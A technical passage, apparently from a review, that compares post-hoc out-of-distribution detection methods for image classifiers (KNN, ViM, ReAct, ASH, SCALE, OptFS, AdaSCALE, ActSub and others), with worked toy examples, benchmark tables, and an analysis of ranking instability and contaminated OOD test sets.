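S(x) = −‖z − z_(k)‖, where z = h(x) / ‖h(x)‖

The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the score depends only on direction.

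Suppose t is the only stored vector and k = 1. The dot product of A and t is 18.25. Dividing it by their lengths, 4.301 and 4.250, gives a cosine of 0.998, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.06. B has a cosine of 0.793 and a distance of about 0.64. KNN therefore ranks A above B, which none of the output scores did.

A larger k makes the score less dependent on any single unusual training image. Sun and colleagues considered ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. They also tried storing a random 1% of the ImageNet training images, with k reduced to 10.

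KNN's main drawback is its memory use. A ResNet-50's 2,048 features take about 8 kilobytes per image at four bytes per number, so a million training images, roughly the size of ImageNet, need about 8 gigabytes. The class means and covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis distance take about 25 megabytes. Storing only 1% of the images reduces KNN's requirement to about 80 megabytes. Doing so had almost no effect on detection, with an average FPR95 of 54.32%, compared with 54.68% when all the images were stored.

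Normalisation was essential here too, lowering FPR95 by 61.05 points on an ImageNet network. Familiar images tended to have longer features in this network, so without normalisation their features could be far apart even when they pointed in similar directions.

KNN also benefits from supervised contrastive training, which moves features of the same class closer together and those of different classes apart. The comparison used a ResNet-18 and five OOD sets for CIFAR-10 (SVHN, cropped LSUN, iSUN, Textures and Places365), and a ResNet-50 and four OOD sets for ImageNet (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures).

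| Average FPR95 | Ordinary training | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, KNN | 29.15% | 11.07% |
| ImageNet, KNN | 54.68% | 38.47% |

The change in loss may not explain the whole improvement on CIFAR-10, because the contrastive network trained for 500 epochs and the ordinary one for 100. Using the contrastive features also requires retraining the network.

The abstract's headline result is a 24.77-point reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet. It compares KNN with SSD+, a version of the Mahalanobis distance, and both used the contrastive ResNet-50. With ordinary training, KNN's advantage over the energy score was much smaller and came entirely from one test set:

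| FPR95, ordinary ResNet-50 | Energy | KNN |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72% | 59.77% |
| SUN | 59.26% | 68.88% |
| Places | 64.92% | 78.15% |
| Textures | 53.72% | 10.90% |
| Average | 58.41% | 54.68% |

Average AUROC even favoured energy, at 86.17% against 84.37%.

Like the energy score, KNN has a theoretical argument based on density, but KNN estimates the density from actual training features. If the k-th neighbour among n stored vectors is at distance r, the estimated density is proportional to k / (n r^(m−1)), where m is the number of features, so a short distance means a high density. Sun and colleagues proved that thresholding the distance is equivalent to the best possible decision under this estimate if OOD features are spread evenly over the regions where training features are rare. The features of real OOD images may not be spread this way, and those of near-OOD images in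 particular may fall where training features are common.

### ViM: a residual and the energy score

ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines a measurement of the features with the logits. Wang, Li and colleagues observed that training features mostly lie near a lower-dimensional subspace of the feature space. An image whose features lie far from that subspace is probably unfamiliar.

The method first moves the origin of the feature space to remove the bias from the last layer. The new origin is o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the weight matrix, and the logits become W(h − o).

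Next it finds the principal subspace, which is spanned by the eigenvectors of XᵀX with the D largest eigenvalues, where the rows of X are the shifted training features. Wang and colleagues set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for smaller ones. The residual r(x) is the length of the part of h(x) − o that lies outside this subspace.

The residual then needs to be on the same scale as the logits. ViM multiplies it by a constant α, the sum of the largest logits of the training images divided by the sum of their residuals. The product αr(x) becomes an extra "virtual" logit for an imaginary OOD class, and the softmax probability of that class is

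p₀ = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ_k exp(ℓ_k))

A high p₀ indicates an unfamiliar image. Since 1/p₀ − 1 equals Σ_k exp(ℓ_k) divided by exp(αr), taking the negative logarithm gives αr − log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k). This has the same ranking as p₀, so with the sign reversed to make higher mean more familiar, ViM is simply

S(x) = energy score − α × residual

The toy network has no bias, so the origin doesn't move. With t as the only training vector and D = 1, the principal subspace is the line through the origin and t. The residual, the part of a vector outside this line, has a length of about 0.24 for A and about 3.76 for B. The formula for α doesn't work here because t has a residual of zero. With α set to 1 instead, A scores 5.55 − 0.24 = 5.31 and B scores 7.20 − 3.76 = 3.44. A ranks first for any α above about 0.47.

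ViM's subspace comes from the training features, as Bitterwolf and colleagues also describe it, not from the classifier's weights. ViM is easy to confuse with NuSA, an earlier score that uses the weights to measure how much of a feature vector lies in the directions that affect the logits. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, call ViM's residual "null space" information. That term fits NuSA better, because ViM's residual can include directions that affect the logits if training features vary little along them.

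The original headline result came from BiT, tested on OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, a set of images selected because they fool detectors. ViM had an average AUROC of 90.91%, ahead of the Mahalanobis distance at 86.62%. Its two components had different strengths:

| AUROC, BiT | Energy | Residual alone | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 84.77% | 80.58% | 91.54% |
| Textures | 81.09% | 97.66% | 98.92% |
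| iNaturalist | 84.47% | 76.76% | 89.30% |
| ImageNet-O | 63.59% | 81.57% | 83.87% |

The combination beat both components on every set. On iNaturalist, though, two other methods did better than ViM. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because iNaturalist images have small residuals, averaging 4.65 compared with 8.16 for Textures. Photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals apparently produce features closer to the subspace of the training images, so ViM adds less to the energy score.

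### GRAM, fDBD and NNGuide

GRAM, from Sastry and Oore's *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019), computes a Gram matrix at every layer of the network. Each matrix records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places. For each class, GRAM stores the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images that the network assigned to that class. It then penalises a new image for values outside the range for its predicted class. With ResNet-34 and DenseNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, GRAM was the best method in 15 of 24 tests, without using OOD images for tuning.

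However, GRAM did poorly at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Early layers contributed most to its success elsewhere, and Gram matrices are often used to represent texture and style, so GRAM may mainly detect differences in style.

fDBD, by Liu and Qin, measures how far the features are from the boundaries between the predicted class and each other class. For one other class, the distance is the difference between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. fDBD averages these distances and divides by the distance between the features and the mean of all training features. The division matters because features far from the mean tend to be far from the boundaries too, even for OOD images.

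In the toy network, B is 3.2 from the boundary and A is 1.5, but if t is the training mean, dividing by the distance to t gives 0.84 for B and 6.1 for A. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, fDBD had an average FPR95 of 51.19% on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, compared with 53.97% for KNN and 58.41% for energy. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and four OOD sets, fDBD had an FPR95 of 31.09%, slightly better than ViM's 32.24%. It added no measurable time to classification.

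*Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) introduces NNGuide, which multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the training images. The method stores 1% of the training features with their energy scores. To measure similarity, it multiplies each stored energy by the cosine between the stored and new features, then averages the ten largest products. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and five OOD sets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures and OpenImage-O), NNGuide lowered the average FPR95 from 40.01% for energy alone to 27.81%. ViM was close behind at 29.86% and had a slightly higher AUROC, 93.00% against 92.89%.

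In the toy network, a large energy score still outweighs the correction. The stored energy is the same for A and B, so their ranking depends only on energy times cosine, which is 5.54 for A and 5.71 for B. NNGuide narrows the gap but still ranks B first.

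## Why does editing activations help, and do ReAct, ASH and SCALE agree on the reason?

The toy network's unfamiliar input, B, gets a high energy score because one large feature feeds directly into a logit. NNGuide leaves that logit unchanged and is meant to offset its effect on the score, whereas activation shaping edits the features that produce the logit.

The three best-known methods make edits that look contradictory. ReAct lowers the largest features, ASH discards all but the largest, and SCALE discards none. Yet each paper reported the best results of its time with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

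### ReAct: clipping the peaks

ReAct replaces each feature h_i with min(h_i, c), where the ceiling c is the same for every feature and every image. Sun and colleagues set c at the 90th percentile of activations on in-distribution images, which was 1.00 for their ResNet-50. They chose this percentile from seven candidates, using random-noise images in place of OOD images.

In the toy network, clipping activations at 3 leaves A unchanged, with an energy score of 5.55. B becomes (3, 1.2, 0, 0.8), which gives logits of (4.2, 0.8) and lowers its energy score from 7.20 to 4.23, so A now ranks above B. Clipping would not change the ranking under MSP, because B's score only falls from 0.998 to 0.968, which is still above A's 0.953.

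Sun and colleagues argue that ReAct works because unfamiliar images have a larger share of their total activation above the ceiling. They model features as normally distributed with negative values set to zero, and assume that features of unfamiliar images vary more and are skewed towards high values. Even without the skew, clipping lowers the features of unfamiliar images much more. Suppose that, before negative values are set to zero, both kinds of feature are centred at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar images and 1 for unfamiliar ones. Clipping at 1 then lowers the average feature value by 0.04 for familiar images and 0.20 for unfamiliar ones.

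To extend this result from features to logits, they assume that each class's weights have a positive sum. They argue that this loses no generality because adding a constant to every weight leaves the probabilities unchanged. However, adding the constant does change the energy score. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and their experiments did not rely on it.

On ImageNet, ReAct had an average FPR95 of 31.43%, compared with 56.48% for ODIN, the best earlier method in the comparison. The abstract reports this as a 25.05% reduction, meaning percentage points. ReAct improved on plain energy by 35 points on iNaturalist but only 6 on Textures. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell only from 35.60% to 32.91%.

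Much of the benefit comes from clipping a few extreme values. Clipping at the 99th percentile lowered FPR95 on ImageNet from 58.41% to 44.57%, about half of the full improvement. Clipping too much raised FPR95, to 74.62% at the 65th percentile.

Sun and colleagues also proposed that batch normalisation causes the peaks. This step in a standard ResNet rescales activations using means and variances from the training data. These statistics don't fit OOD images, so the rescaling can produce very large values. When they recalculated the statistics on a batch of OOD images, the peaks disappeared and the energy score's AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct. This method can't serve as a detector because it requires a batch of images already known to be OOD.

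Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation. ReAct also helped networks with two other kinds of normalisation, lowering FPR95 from 66.28% to 51.58% with group normalisation and from 50.34% to 26.80% with weight normalisation. *VRA* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) found that ReAct made the older VGG-16 network worse at OOD detection, raising FPR95 from 50.49% to 59.02% with batch normalisation and from 54.33% to 67.81% without it.

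### ASH: keeping only the largest features

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced ASH. It sets all features below a chosen percentile to zero, often removing 90% of them, and has three variants:

- ASH-P (pruning) leaves the surviving features unchanged.
- ASH-B (binarising) gives every survivor the same value, which is the sum of all the features before pruning divided by the number of survivors.
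- ASH-S (scaling) multiplies every survivor by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of the features before pruning and s₂ is the sum after it.

If ASH-S keeps the top two of the toy network's four features, it keeps 3 and 2.5 for A, which gives a factor of exp(8/5.5) = 4.28. For B it keeps 6 and 1.2, which gives a factor of exp(8/7.2) = 3.04. The leading logits become about 23.6 for A and 21.9 for B. The other logit is zero for both inputs, so the energy scores nearly equal the leading logits, and A ranks first.

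The factor is larger for A because its activation is more spread out. A's top two features contain 69% of its total activation, compared with 90% for B. The ratio s₁/s₂ increases as the surviving features' share of the total decreases. If the top 10% of an image's features contain half of its total activation, the factor is exp(2) = 7.4, but if they contain 80%, it is exp(1.25) = 3.5. Doubling every feature would double both sums and leave the factor unchanged, so the factor depends on how activation is distributed across features, not on its overall strength.

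The exponential in ASH-S also matters. Multiplying by s₁/s₂ instead would make both leading logits in the toy network exactly 8. With the ResNet-50, FPR95 was 36.72% for the linear version and 22.80% for the exponential one.

The percentile also has to come from each image's own features. FPR95 rose from 22.80% to 54.74% with a single threshold, taken from the training data, for all images. This is probably because fewer features pass a fixed threshold when an image produces weak activations. The features that pass then make up a small share of the total activation, so a weak response is multiplied by a large factor.

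The following results are for the ResNet-50, with ASH-P removing 60% of the features, ASH-B 65% and ASH-S 90%.

| FPR95 | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.72% | 59.26% | 64.92% | 53.72% | 58.41% |
| ReAct | 20.38% | 24.20% | 33.85% | 47.30% | 31.43% |
| ASH-P | 44.57% | 52.88% | 61.79% | 42.06% | 50.32% |
| ASH-B | 14.21% | 22.08% | 33.45% | 21.17% | 22.73% |
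| ASH-S | 11.49% | 27.98% | 39.78% | 11.93% | 22.80% |

ASH-S beat ReAct on average, but mostly because of Textures. On the two sets of scene photographs, SUN and Places, ReAct was better.

Djurisic and colleagues conjecture that large networks produce redundant features and that pruning removes them. If that were the main reason ASH works, pruning alone should have given most of the improvement. But ASH-P, which only prunes, lowered the average FPR95 by 8 points, while ASH-S, which also scales up the remaining activations, lowered it by almost 36.

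Another experiment in the ASH paper suggests that the positions of the largest features are informative on their own. After 65% of the features were removed, each remaining feature was replaced with a random number between 0 and 10. FPR95 was 45.37%, better than plain energy and even ASH-P. Random values erase both the original peaks and the total activation, so the score depends mainly on whether the remaining features have large weights for the same class. ASH-B also uses this information, along with the total activation. In the toy network, it turns both inputs into (4, 4, 0, 0) because the same two features remain and the totals are equal.

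Both ReAct and ASH work best with energy, although they also improve other output scores. Djurisic and colleagues reran the unedited scores, so the starting points differ slightly:

| FPR95, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Without → with ReAct | Without → with ASH |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.95% → 58.28% | 64.76% → 37.86% |
| ODIN | 56.48% → 44.10% | 50.80% → 28.59% |
| Energy | 58.41% → 31.43% | 57.47% → 22.80% |

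DICE, another 2022 method, edits the last layer's weights instead of the features. It uses in-distribution data to find the features that matter most for each class and ignores the others (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*). DICE's average FPR95 was 34.75% alone and 27.25% with ReAct.

### SCALE: keeping the factor and dropping the pruning

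*Scaling for Training-Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCALE, which calculates the same factor as ASH-S but applies it to all the features. The sum s₂ still covers only the largest features, usually the top 15%. In the toy network, A's logits become (23.6, 10.7) and B's become (21.9, 2.4). The second logits are too small to affect the energy scores noticeably, so ASH-S and SCALE give the same result here.

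SCALE multiplies every logit, apart from its bias term, by the same factor, so classification accuracy stays at 76.18%. ASH-S lowers it to 75.51% if the edited features are also used to predict the label.

According to the paper's abstract, the benefits of ASH "derive only from scaling, while pruning is detrimental". The argument is based on the assumptions that an image's features follow a normal distribution before the ReLU, and that familiar images have a higher mean than unfamiliar ones but the same variance.

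For example, suppose the standard deviation is 1 and the mean is 1 for a familiar image and 0 for an unfamiliar one. After the ReLU, the top 15% of features contain 35% of the familiar image's total activation and 58% of the unfamiliar image's. The scaling factors are therefore 16.9 and 5.5, which favours the familiar image. Pruning, however, removes 65% of the familiar image's activation and 42% of the unfamiliar image's. The published proof uses approximations that are poor in this range, but this direct calculation reaches the same conclusion.

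On the four test sets in the table above, SCALE averaged an FPR95 of 20.05%, almost 3 points better than ASH-S. ASH-S was better only on Textures, at 11.93% against 12.93%. On the OpenOOD test sets, SCALE also did best at the percentile where the factor separated images well. Its near-OOD FPR95 was 59.76% at the 85th percentile but 78.62% at the 95th, where the sum s₂ covers only about 100 of the 2,048 features.

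### VRA and OptFS: solving for the best edit

ReAct's clipping rule was a guess about which edit would work, so two later papers tried to derive the best one. Xu, Lian and colleagues looked for a function g that raises familiar features relative to unfamiliar ones while changing the familiar ones as little as possible. The solution is

g(z) = z + λ(1 − p_out(z) / p_in(z))

where p_in(z) and p_out(z) are the densities of the feature value z among ID and OOD images, and λ controls the size of the edit. If a value is twice as common among OOD images, g lowers it by λ. If it never occurs among them, g raises it by λ.

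In practice, the OOD density is unknown. Measurements with ImageNet and three OOD sets showed that the best function lowers very small and very large values and raises those in between. VRA approximates this function by setting small features to zero and clipping large ones. A variant, VRA+, also adds a constant to the features in the middle range.

With the ResNet-50, VRA had an average FPR95 of 25.49% and VRA+ 23.31%. The paper presents these as new records, but its row for ASH contains the results of ASH-P, the weakest variant. ASH-B and ASH-S had already reached 22.73% and 22.80% on the same test sets.

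For OptFS, Zhao and colleagues divided the range of feature values into 100 intervals and solved for the best multiplier in each. The method measures how much the features in an interval contribute to the top logit, where each feature contributes its value times its weight. If OOD images are available, the best multiplier is proportional to the difference between the average ID and OOD contributions. The resulting curve looks much like those of ReAct and VRA, except that it gives the smallest features a negative multiplier instead of removing them.

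The usual version of OptFS drops the OOD term and uses only the average ID contribution. Dropping the term made almost no difference on seven of eight OOD sets, but on the eighth, ImageNet-O, AUROC fell from 70.19% with the OOD data to 59.33% without it.

The word "optimal" in the paper's title has a narrow meaning. OptFS maximises the average gap between ID and OOD logits, not the AUROC, and it gives a particular feature value the same multiplier in every image. ASH and SCALE instead use a factor that depends on the whole image. The main advantage of OptFS is on architectures other than the ResNet-50. With the ResNet-50, its energy version had an FPR95 of 39.75% across the eight OOD sets, better than ReAct's 42.29% but worse than ASH-S's 34.70%.

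### Does pruning do harm?

The evidence on pruning seems contradictory. Xu, Chen and colleagues found that with pruning alone, AUROC falls steadily as more activations are pruned. But Djurisic and colleagues found that ASH-P beat plain energy on all four of their test sets, and Zhao and colleagues also found an improvement when they tested it on eight sets.

| FPR95, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Without pruning | With pruning |
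|---|---|---|
| No scaling, four sets (Djurisic and colleagues) | 58.41% | 50.32% |
| No scaling, eight sets (Zhao and colleagues) | 60.97% | 55.30% |
| With scaling, near-OOD (Xu, Chen and colleagues) | 59.76% | 62.03% |
| With scaling, far-OOD (Xu, Chen and colleagues) | 16.53% | 16.86% |

The last two rows compare SCALE with ASH-S at the same percentile, so they isolate the effect of adding pruning to scaling. Pruning lowered performance by 2.27 points on near-OOD images and 0.33 on far-OOD images. Scaling therefore accounts for most of ASH-S's benefit, as Xu, Chen and colleagues argue. Their stronger claim, that pruning never contributes anything, conflicts with the first two rows. In their list of contributions, they claim only that pruning may do harm in some scenarios.

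OptFS suggests that Xu, Chen and colleagues are wrong to assume, in their argument against pruning, that the logits fall in proportion to the activation removed. Removing a feature that has a negative weight for the top class raises that class's logit. OptFS assigns negative multipliers to small features, which indicates that, on average, these features lower the top logit of familiar images.

The toy network can show both cases. With its original weights, removing the two smallest features lowers A's energy score by 0.04 and B's by 0.001, so pruning makes the wrong ranking slightly worse. If class 1 instead has a weight of −0.5 for the third and fourth features, A's leading logit is 4.25 and B's is 6.8. Pruning raises them to 5.5 and 7.2, which narrows B's lead from 2.55 to 1.7.

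This could also explain why the amount of pruning matters. Pruning 60% of the features mostly removes small values, while pruning 85% or 90% also removes medium ones that support the predicted class. This explanation doesn't account for why Xu, Chen and colleagues saw no benefit even from light pruning. To settle that, someone would have to test pruning alone at every percentile on the same network and test sets.

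### Which explanations can hold together?

ReAct and ASH are less opposed than they look, because ReAct, ASH-B and ASH-S all reduce the advantage of an image whose activation is concentrated in a few features. ReAct clips large features but doesn't remove them, so they usually remain among the largest. ASH-B gives all the top features the same value. ASH-S doesn't flatten them, but it scales the image's features by a smaller factor when a few of them dominate.

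If ReAct and ASH corrected different faults, using both should work better than using either one. Djurisic and colleagues combined them on the ResNet-50 and got an FPR95 of 24.88%, better than ReAct's 31.43% but worse than the 22.80% of ASH-S alone. They didn't retune the clipping threshold for the combination, so this is only moderate evidence that the two methods correct largely the same fault. Combining DICE with ReAct did work better than using either one, which suggests that DICE adds something different.

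The assumptions behind ReAct and SCALE are harder to reconcile. SCALE assumes that familiar images have a higher mean activation than unfamiliar ones, with equal variance. If so, ReAct should make detection worse, because clipping removes a larger share of the familiar image's activation. In the example with means of 1 and 0, clipping at 2 removes 7.7% of the familiar image's activation and only 2.1% of the unfamiliar image's.

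ReAct's assumptions can explain both methods. In the earlier example, familiar and unfamiliar features are both centred at 0.5, but the unfamiliar ones are twice as variable. The top 15% of features contain 35% of the familiar total and 44% of the unfamiliar total, so SCALE's factor is 16.9 for the familiar image and 9.6 for the unfamiliar one. VRA's measurements also support this explanation, since OOD features were more common at both extremes. The means may differ as well, but that alone can't explain why clipping works.

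None of these accounts explains why the positions of the largest features were enough to beat plain energy when their values were random. The accounts also require non-negative features, because with negative ones the ratio s₁/s₂ no longer measures how spread out the activation is.

### AdaSCALE: a different percentile for each image

SCALE uses the same percentile for every image. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025) estimates how likely each image is to be OOD and chooses the percentile accordingly. Familiar-looking images get a higher percentile, which makes s₂ smaller and the factor larger.

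To make the estimate, AdaSCALE slightly shifts the pixel values that matter least to the prediction and runs the network again. The largest features tend to change more for OOD images than for in-distribution ones. Adding a correction term based on the size of the features after the shift lowers near-OOD FPR95 from 59.43% to 58.97% with a ResNet-50. AdaSCALE then ranks the estimate against those of some in-distribution images, and ten such images were enough to get nearly the full benefit. Unlike SCALE, the method requires a backward pass and a second forward pass.

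Suppose AdaSCALE's first estimate is right in the toy network, so it calculates s₂ from only the top feature for A and from the top three for B. The leading logits become 79.2 for A and 19.6 for B, a far wider gap than SCALE's. If the estimate is wrong and the two settings are swapped, the logits become 17.2 for A and 27.3 for B, and B ranks first again. AdaSCALE therefore amplifies the effect of its first estimate whether that estimate is right or wrong.

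In Regmi's tests on eight ImageNet architectures, AdaSCALE lowered the average near-OOD FPR95 from OptFS's 71.91% to 61.17%, and the far-OOD FPR95 from 38.25% to 29.96%. The gains of 14.94% and 21.67% in the abstract are relative reductions, equivalent to 10.74 and 8.29 percentage points.

In Regmi's test with the ResNet-50, AdaSCALE reached 58.98% on near-OOD, compared with 67.76% for SCALE. The SCALE paper reported 59.76% for its method, also with a ResNet-50. MSP also did much worse in Regmi's test, with a near-OOD AUROC of 60.21% instead of 76.02%, so the numbers in the two papers are not directly comparable.

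### Activation Subspaces: shaping only what affects the decision

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) splits the features into two parts before shaping them. A singular value decomposition of the last layer's weights orders the directions in feature space by how strongly they affect the logits. The "decisive" part contains the directions with strong effects, and the "insignificant" part contains the rest. The method, ActSub, places the boundary so that the two parts have about the same average length on the training images.

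ActSub applies SCALE or another shaping method to the decisive part and computes its energy. For the insignificant part, it measures the cosine similarity to the nearest images in a random 10% of the training set. The final score is the energy multiplied by a power of this similarity, with the exponent tuned on validation data.

In the toy network, the decisive part of B is (3.6, 3.6, 0.4, 0.4), an even pattern that produces the same logits as B. The peak lies entirely in the insignificant part, (2.4, −2.4, −0.4, 0.4). The insignificant part of the training vector t is (0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the insignificant part of A but only 0.29 with that of B. Clipping the decisive part at 3 would leave B with an energy score of about 6.0, still above A's 5.55. In this example, then, ReAct works only because it responds to the insignificant part, which has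 no effect on the logits.

On the OpenOOD test sets with a ResNet-50, ActSub improved all three shaping methods:

| FPR95 | Near-OOD, alone → with ActSub | Far-OOD, alone → with ActSub |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 66.75% → 65.36% | 26.31% → 15.57% |
| ASH-S | 62.03% → 52.46% | 16.86% → 14.22% |
| SCALE | 59.76% → 52.60% | 16.53% → 14.29% |

Both parts of the score contributed. Shaping the decisive part with SCALE, without the similarity term, gave an FPR95 of 56.39% on near-OOD, already better than ordinary SCALE. On far-OOD it gave 29.31%, much worse than ordinary SCALE, but adding the similarity term offset this increase. On Textures, adding the term likewise lowered FPR95 from 43.48% to 11.01%.

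The last two rows of the table show that SCALE's 2.27-point advantage over ASH-S on near-OOD images disappears when both work on the decisive part. Zöngür and colleagues argue that the insignificant directions affect which features are largest, so pruning can remove different features from two images with identical logits. If they are right, some of the harm that Xu, Chen and colleagues attributed to pruning came from choosing the wrong features to prune.

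## Does the best score stay best when the test data change?

The record results of ReAct, ASH and SCALE come from only a few OOD test sets. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (*No True State-of-the-Art?*, 2021) compared three older scores, MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found that none was inherently better than the others. Earlier papers had reported clear winners, but on datasets they had chosen. Tajwar and colleagues also built toy datasets in which the winner depended on the structure of the ID and OOD data.

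### Six scores on three benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues later tested many more methods under one protocol. The table gives the AUROC of six of them, first on near-OOD and then on far-OOD images. ImageNet-1K is the usual thousand-class version of ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset. Both use the same OOD test sets.

| AUROC, near / far | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 |
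|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03% / 90.73% | 83.34% / 90.13% | 76.02% / 85.23% |
| Energy | 87.58% / 91.21% | 82.50% / 90.86% | 75.89% / 89.47% |
| ReAct | 87.11% / 90.42% | 81.87% / 92.31% | 77.38% / 93.67% |
| ViM | 88.68% / 93.48% | 78.68% / 91.26% | 72.08% / 92.68% |
| KNN | 90.64% / 92.96% | 81.57% / 93.16% | 71.10% / 90.18% |
| ASH | 75.27% / 78.49% | 82.38% / 93.90% | 78.17% / 95.74% |

On near-OOD images, the order from best to worst for CIFAR-10 is KNN, ViM, MSP, energy, ReAct, ASH. For ImageNet-1K, it is ASH, ReAct, MSP, energy, ViM, KNN. KNN scores 15.4 points higher than ASH on CIFAR-10 but 7.1 points lower on ImageNet-1K.

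Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With n methods and a difference d between each method's two ranks, it equals

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here the rank differences are 5 each for KNN and ASH, 3 each for ViM and ReAct, and 0 for MSP and energy. Their squares add up to 68, so the correlation is 1 − 408/210 = −0.94. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders would give a value this low. For far-OOD images the correlation is −0.43. This is much weaker evidence, because about one in five random orders would give a value that low or lower.

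The near-perfect reversal also depends on which methods we compare. ReAct and ASH both edit the features and then compute the energy score, so their ranks are likely to rise and fall together. Across all 19 post-hoc methods that Zhang and colleagues ran on both benchmarks, the correlation is +0.28 for near-OOD and +0.19 for far-OOD. A method's rank on CIFAR-10 therefore predicts its rank on ImageNet-1K poorly, but the order doesn't generally reverse.

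The network changes from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50 along with the data, which confounds this comparison. The ImageNet-200 results use a ResNet-18, as the CIFAR-10 results do. Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, the correlation for the six methods is −0.43 on near-OOD images and −0.31 on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, ASH is 12 points behind the next-worst method for CIFAR-10 but less than a point behind MSP for ImageNet-200. A change of architecture can't explain these differences, although the two networks learned different weights from different images.

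The near-OOD and far-OOD results for ImageNet-200 give the cleanest comparison, because the trained networks and ID images are the same and only the OOD images change. MSP falls from first of the six methods on near-OOD images to last on far-OOD images, while ASH rises from third to first and KNN from fifth to second. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.49. The CIFAR-100 rankings are also negatively correlated, at −0.66. Energy ranks first on near-OOD images, with 80.91%, but fifth on far-OOD images, where KNN leads with 82.40%.

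Across all 19 methods, the near-OOD and far-OOD rankings for ImageNet-200 have a correlation of +0.57. Methods that do badly on both groups, such as GRAM and the plain Mahalanobis distance, raise this correlation. The test data mostly change the order among the stronger methods, where the differences can be small. On these near-OOD images, five of the six methods in the table are within two points of each other.

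MSP may rank low on far-OOD partly because of tuning. Zhang and colleagues chose each method's settings on held-out images from OpenImage-O, which is also the source of one of the far-OOD test sets. MSP has no settings to tune, so it could not benefit from this.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a consistent winner partly to inconsistent evaluation in earlier work. This may have hidden the problem, since researchers who test on different datasets can each find a different winner. But it can't explain why the ranking still changes within a table that uses a single protocol.

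### Known classes in the test sets

Some of the images labeled OOD in these tests are in-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet and looked for objects from any of ImageNet's thousand classes. They left out unclear cases.

| Test set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
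| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category overlaps with a known class. For example, Places has a category called "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class called "hay". In other cases an image happens to include a known object, as when a photograph of a table knife also shows a plate.

SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD. If a detector separated the truly unfamiliar images perfectly but gave images of known objects the same range of scores as ordinary ID images, its AUROC on SSB-hard would be 100% for the 58.4% of images that are unfamiliar and 50% for the rest, or 79.2% overall. The real limit may be higher, because a known object in the background can reasonably get a lower score than one in the centre. Still, contamination could partly explain why no near-OOD result for ImageNet-1K in the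 table above reaches 80%.

Contamination lowers the measured performance of good detectors most. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges, which are an ImageNet class, in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, so the detector accepted the image, which counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, so the detector rejected the image, which counted as a success.

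With enough such images, the ranking can reverse. Suppose 60 of 100 supposedly OOD images contain a known object. A strong detector accepts 57 of these 60 and 4 of the other 40, so its FPR95 is 61%. A weaker detector misses the known object in half of the 60, so it accepts 30 of them and 12 of the other 40, for an FPR95 of 42%. Without the contaminated images, the strong detector's FPR95 is 10% and the weaker one's is 30%.

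Some published results are better than an ideal detector could achieve. On Places, a detector that accepted 95% of the images with known objects, and no others, would have an FPR95 of about 57%. ReAct's was 33.85%, so it must have rejected at least 43% of the images with known objects, even if every image it accepted contained one. On Textures, the ideal detector would have an FPR95 of about 24%. KNN's was 10.90%, so it must have rejected more than half of the images with known objects.

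Contamination can't account for all of KNN's advantage over energy on Textures. Energy accepted more than half of the images as in-distribution, about twice the share that contain a known object. Many of the images it accepted therefore contained no known object, and KNN avoided those mistakes.

Bitterwolf and colleagues used a vision transformer to measure the effect of removing contaminated images from four of the test sets. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis distance improved more on all four sets, so the contaminated images had made the two methods look more alike than they were.

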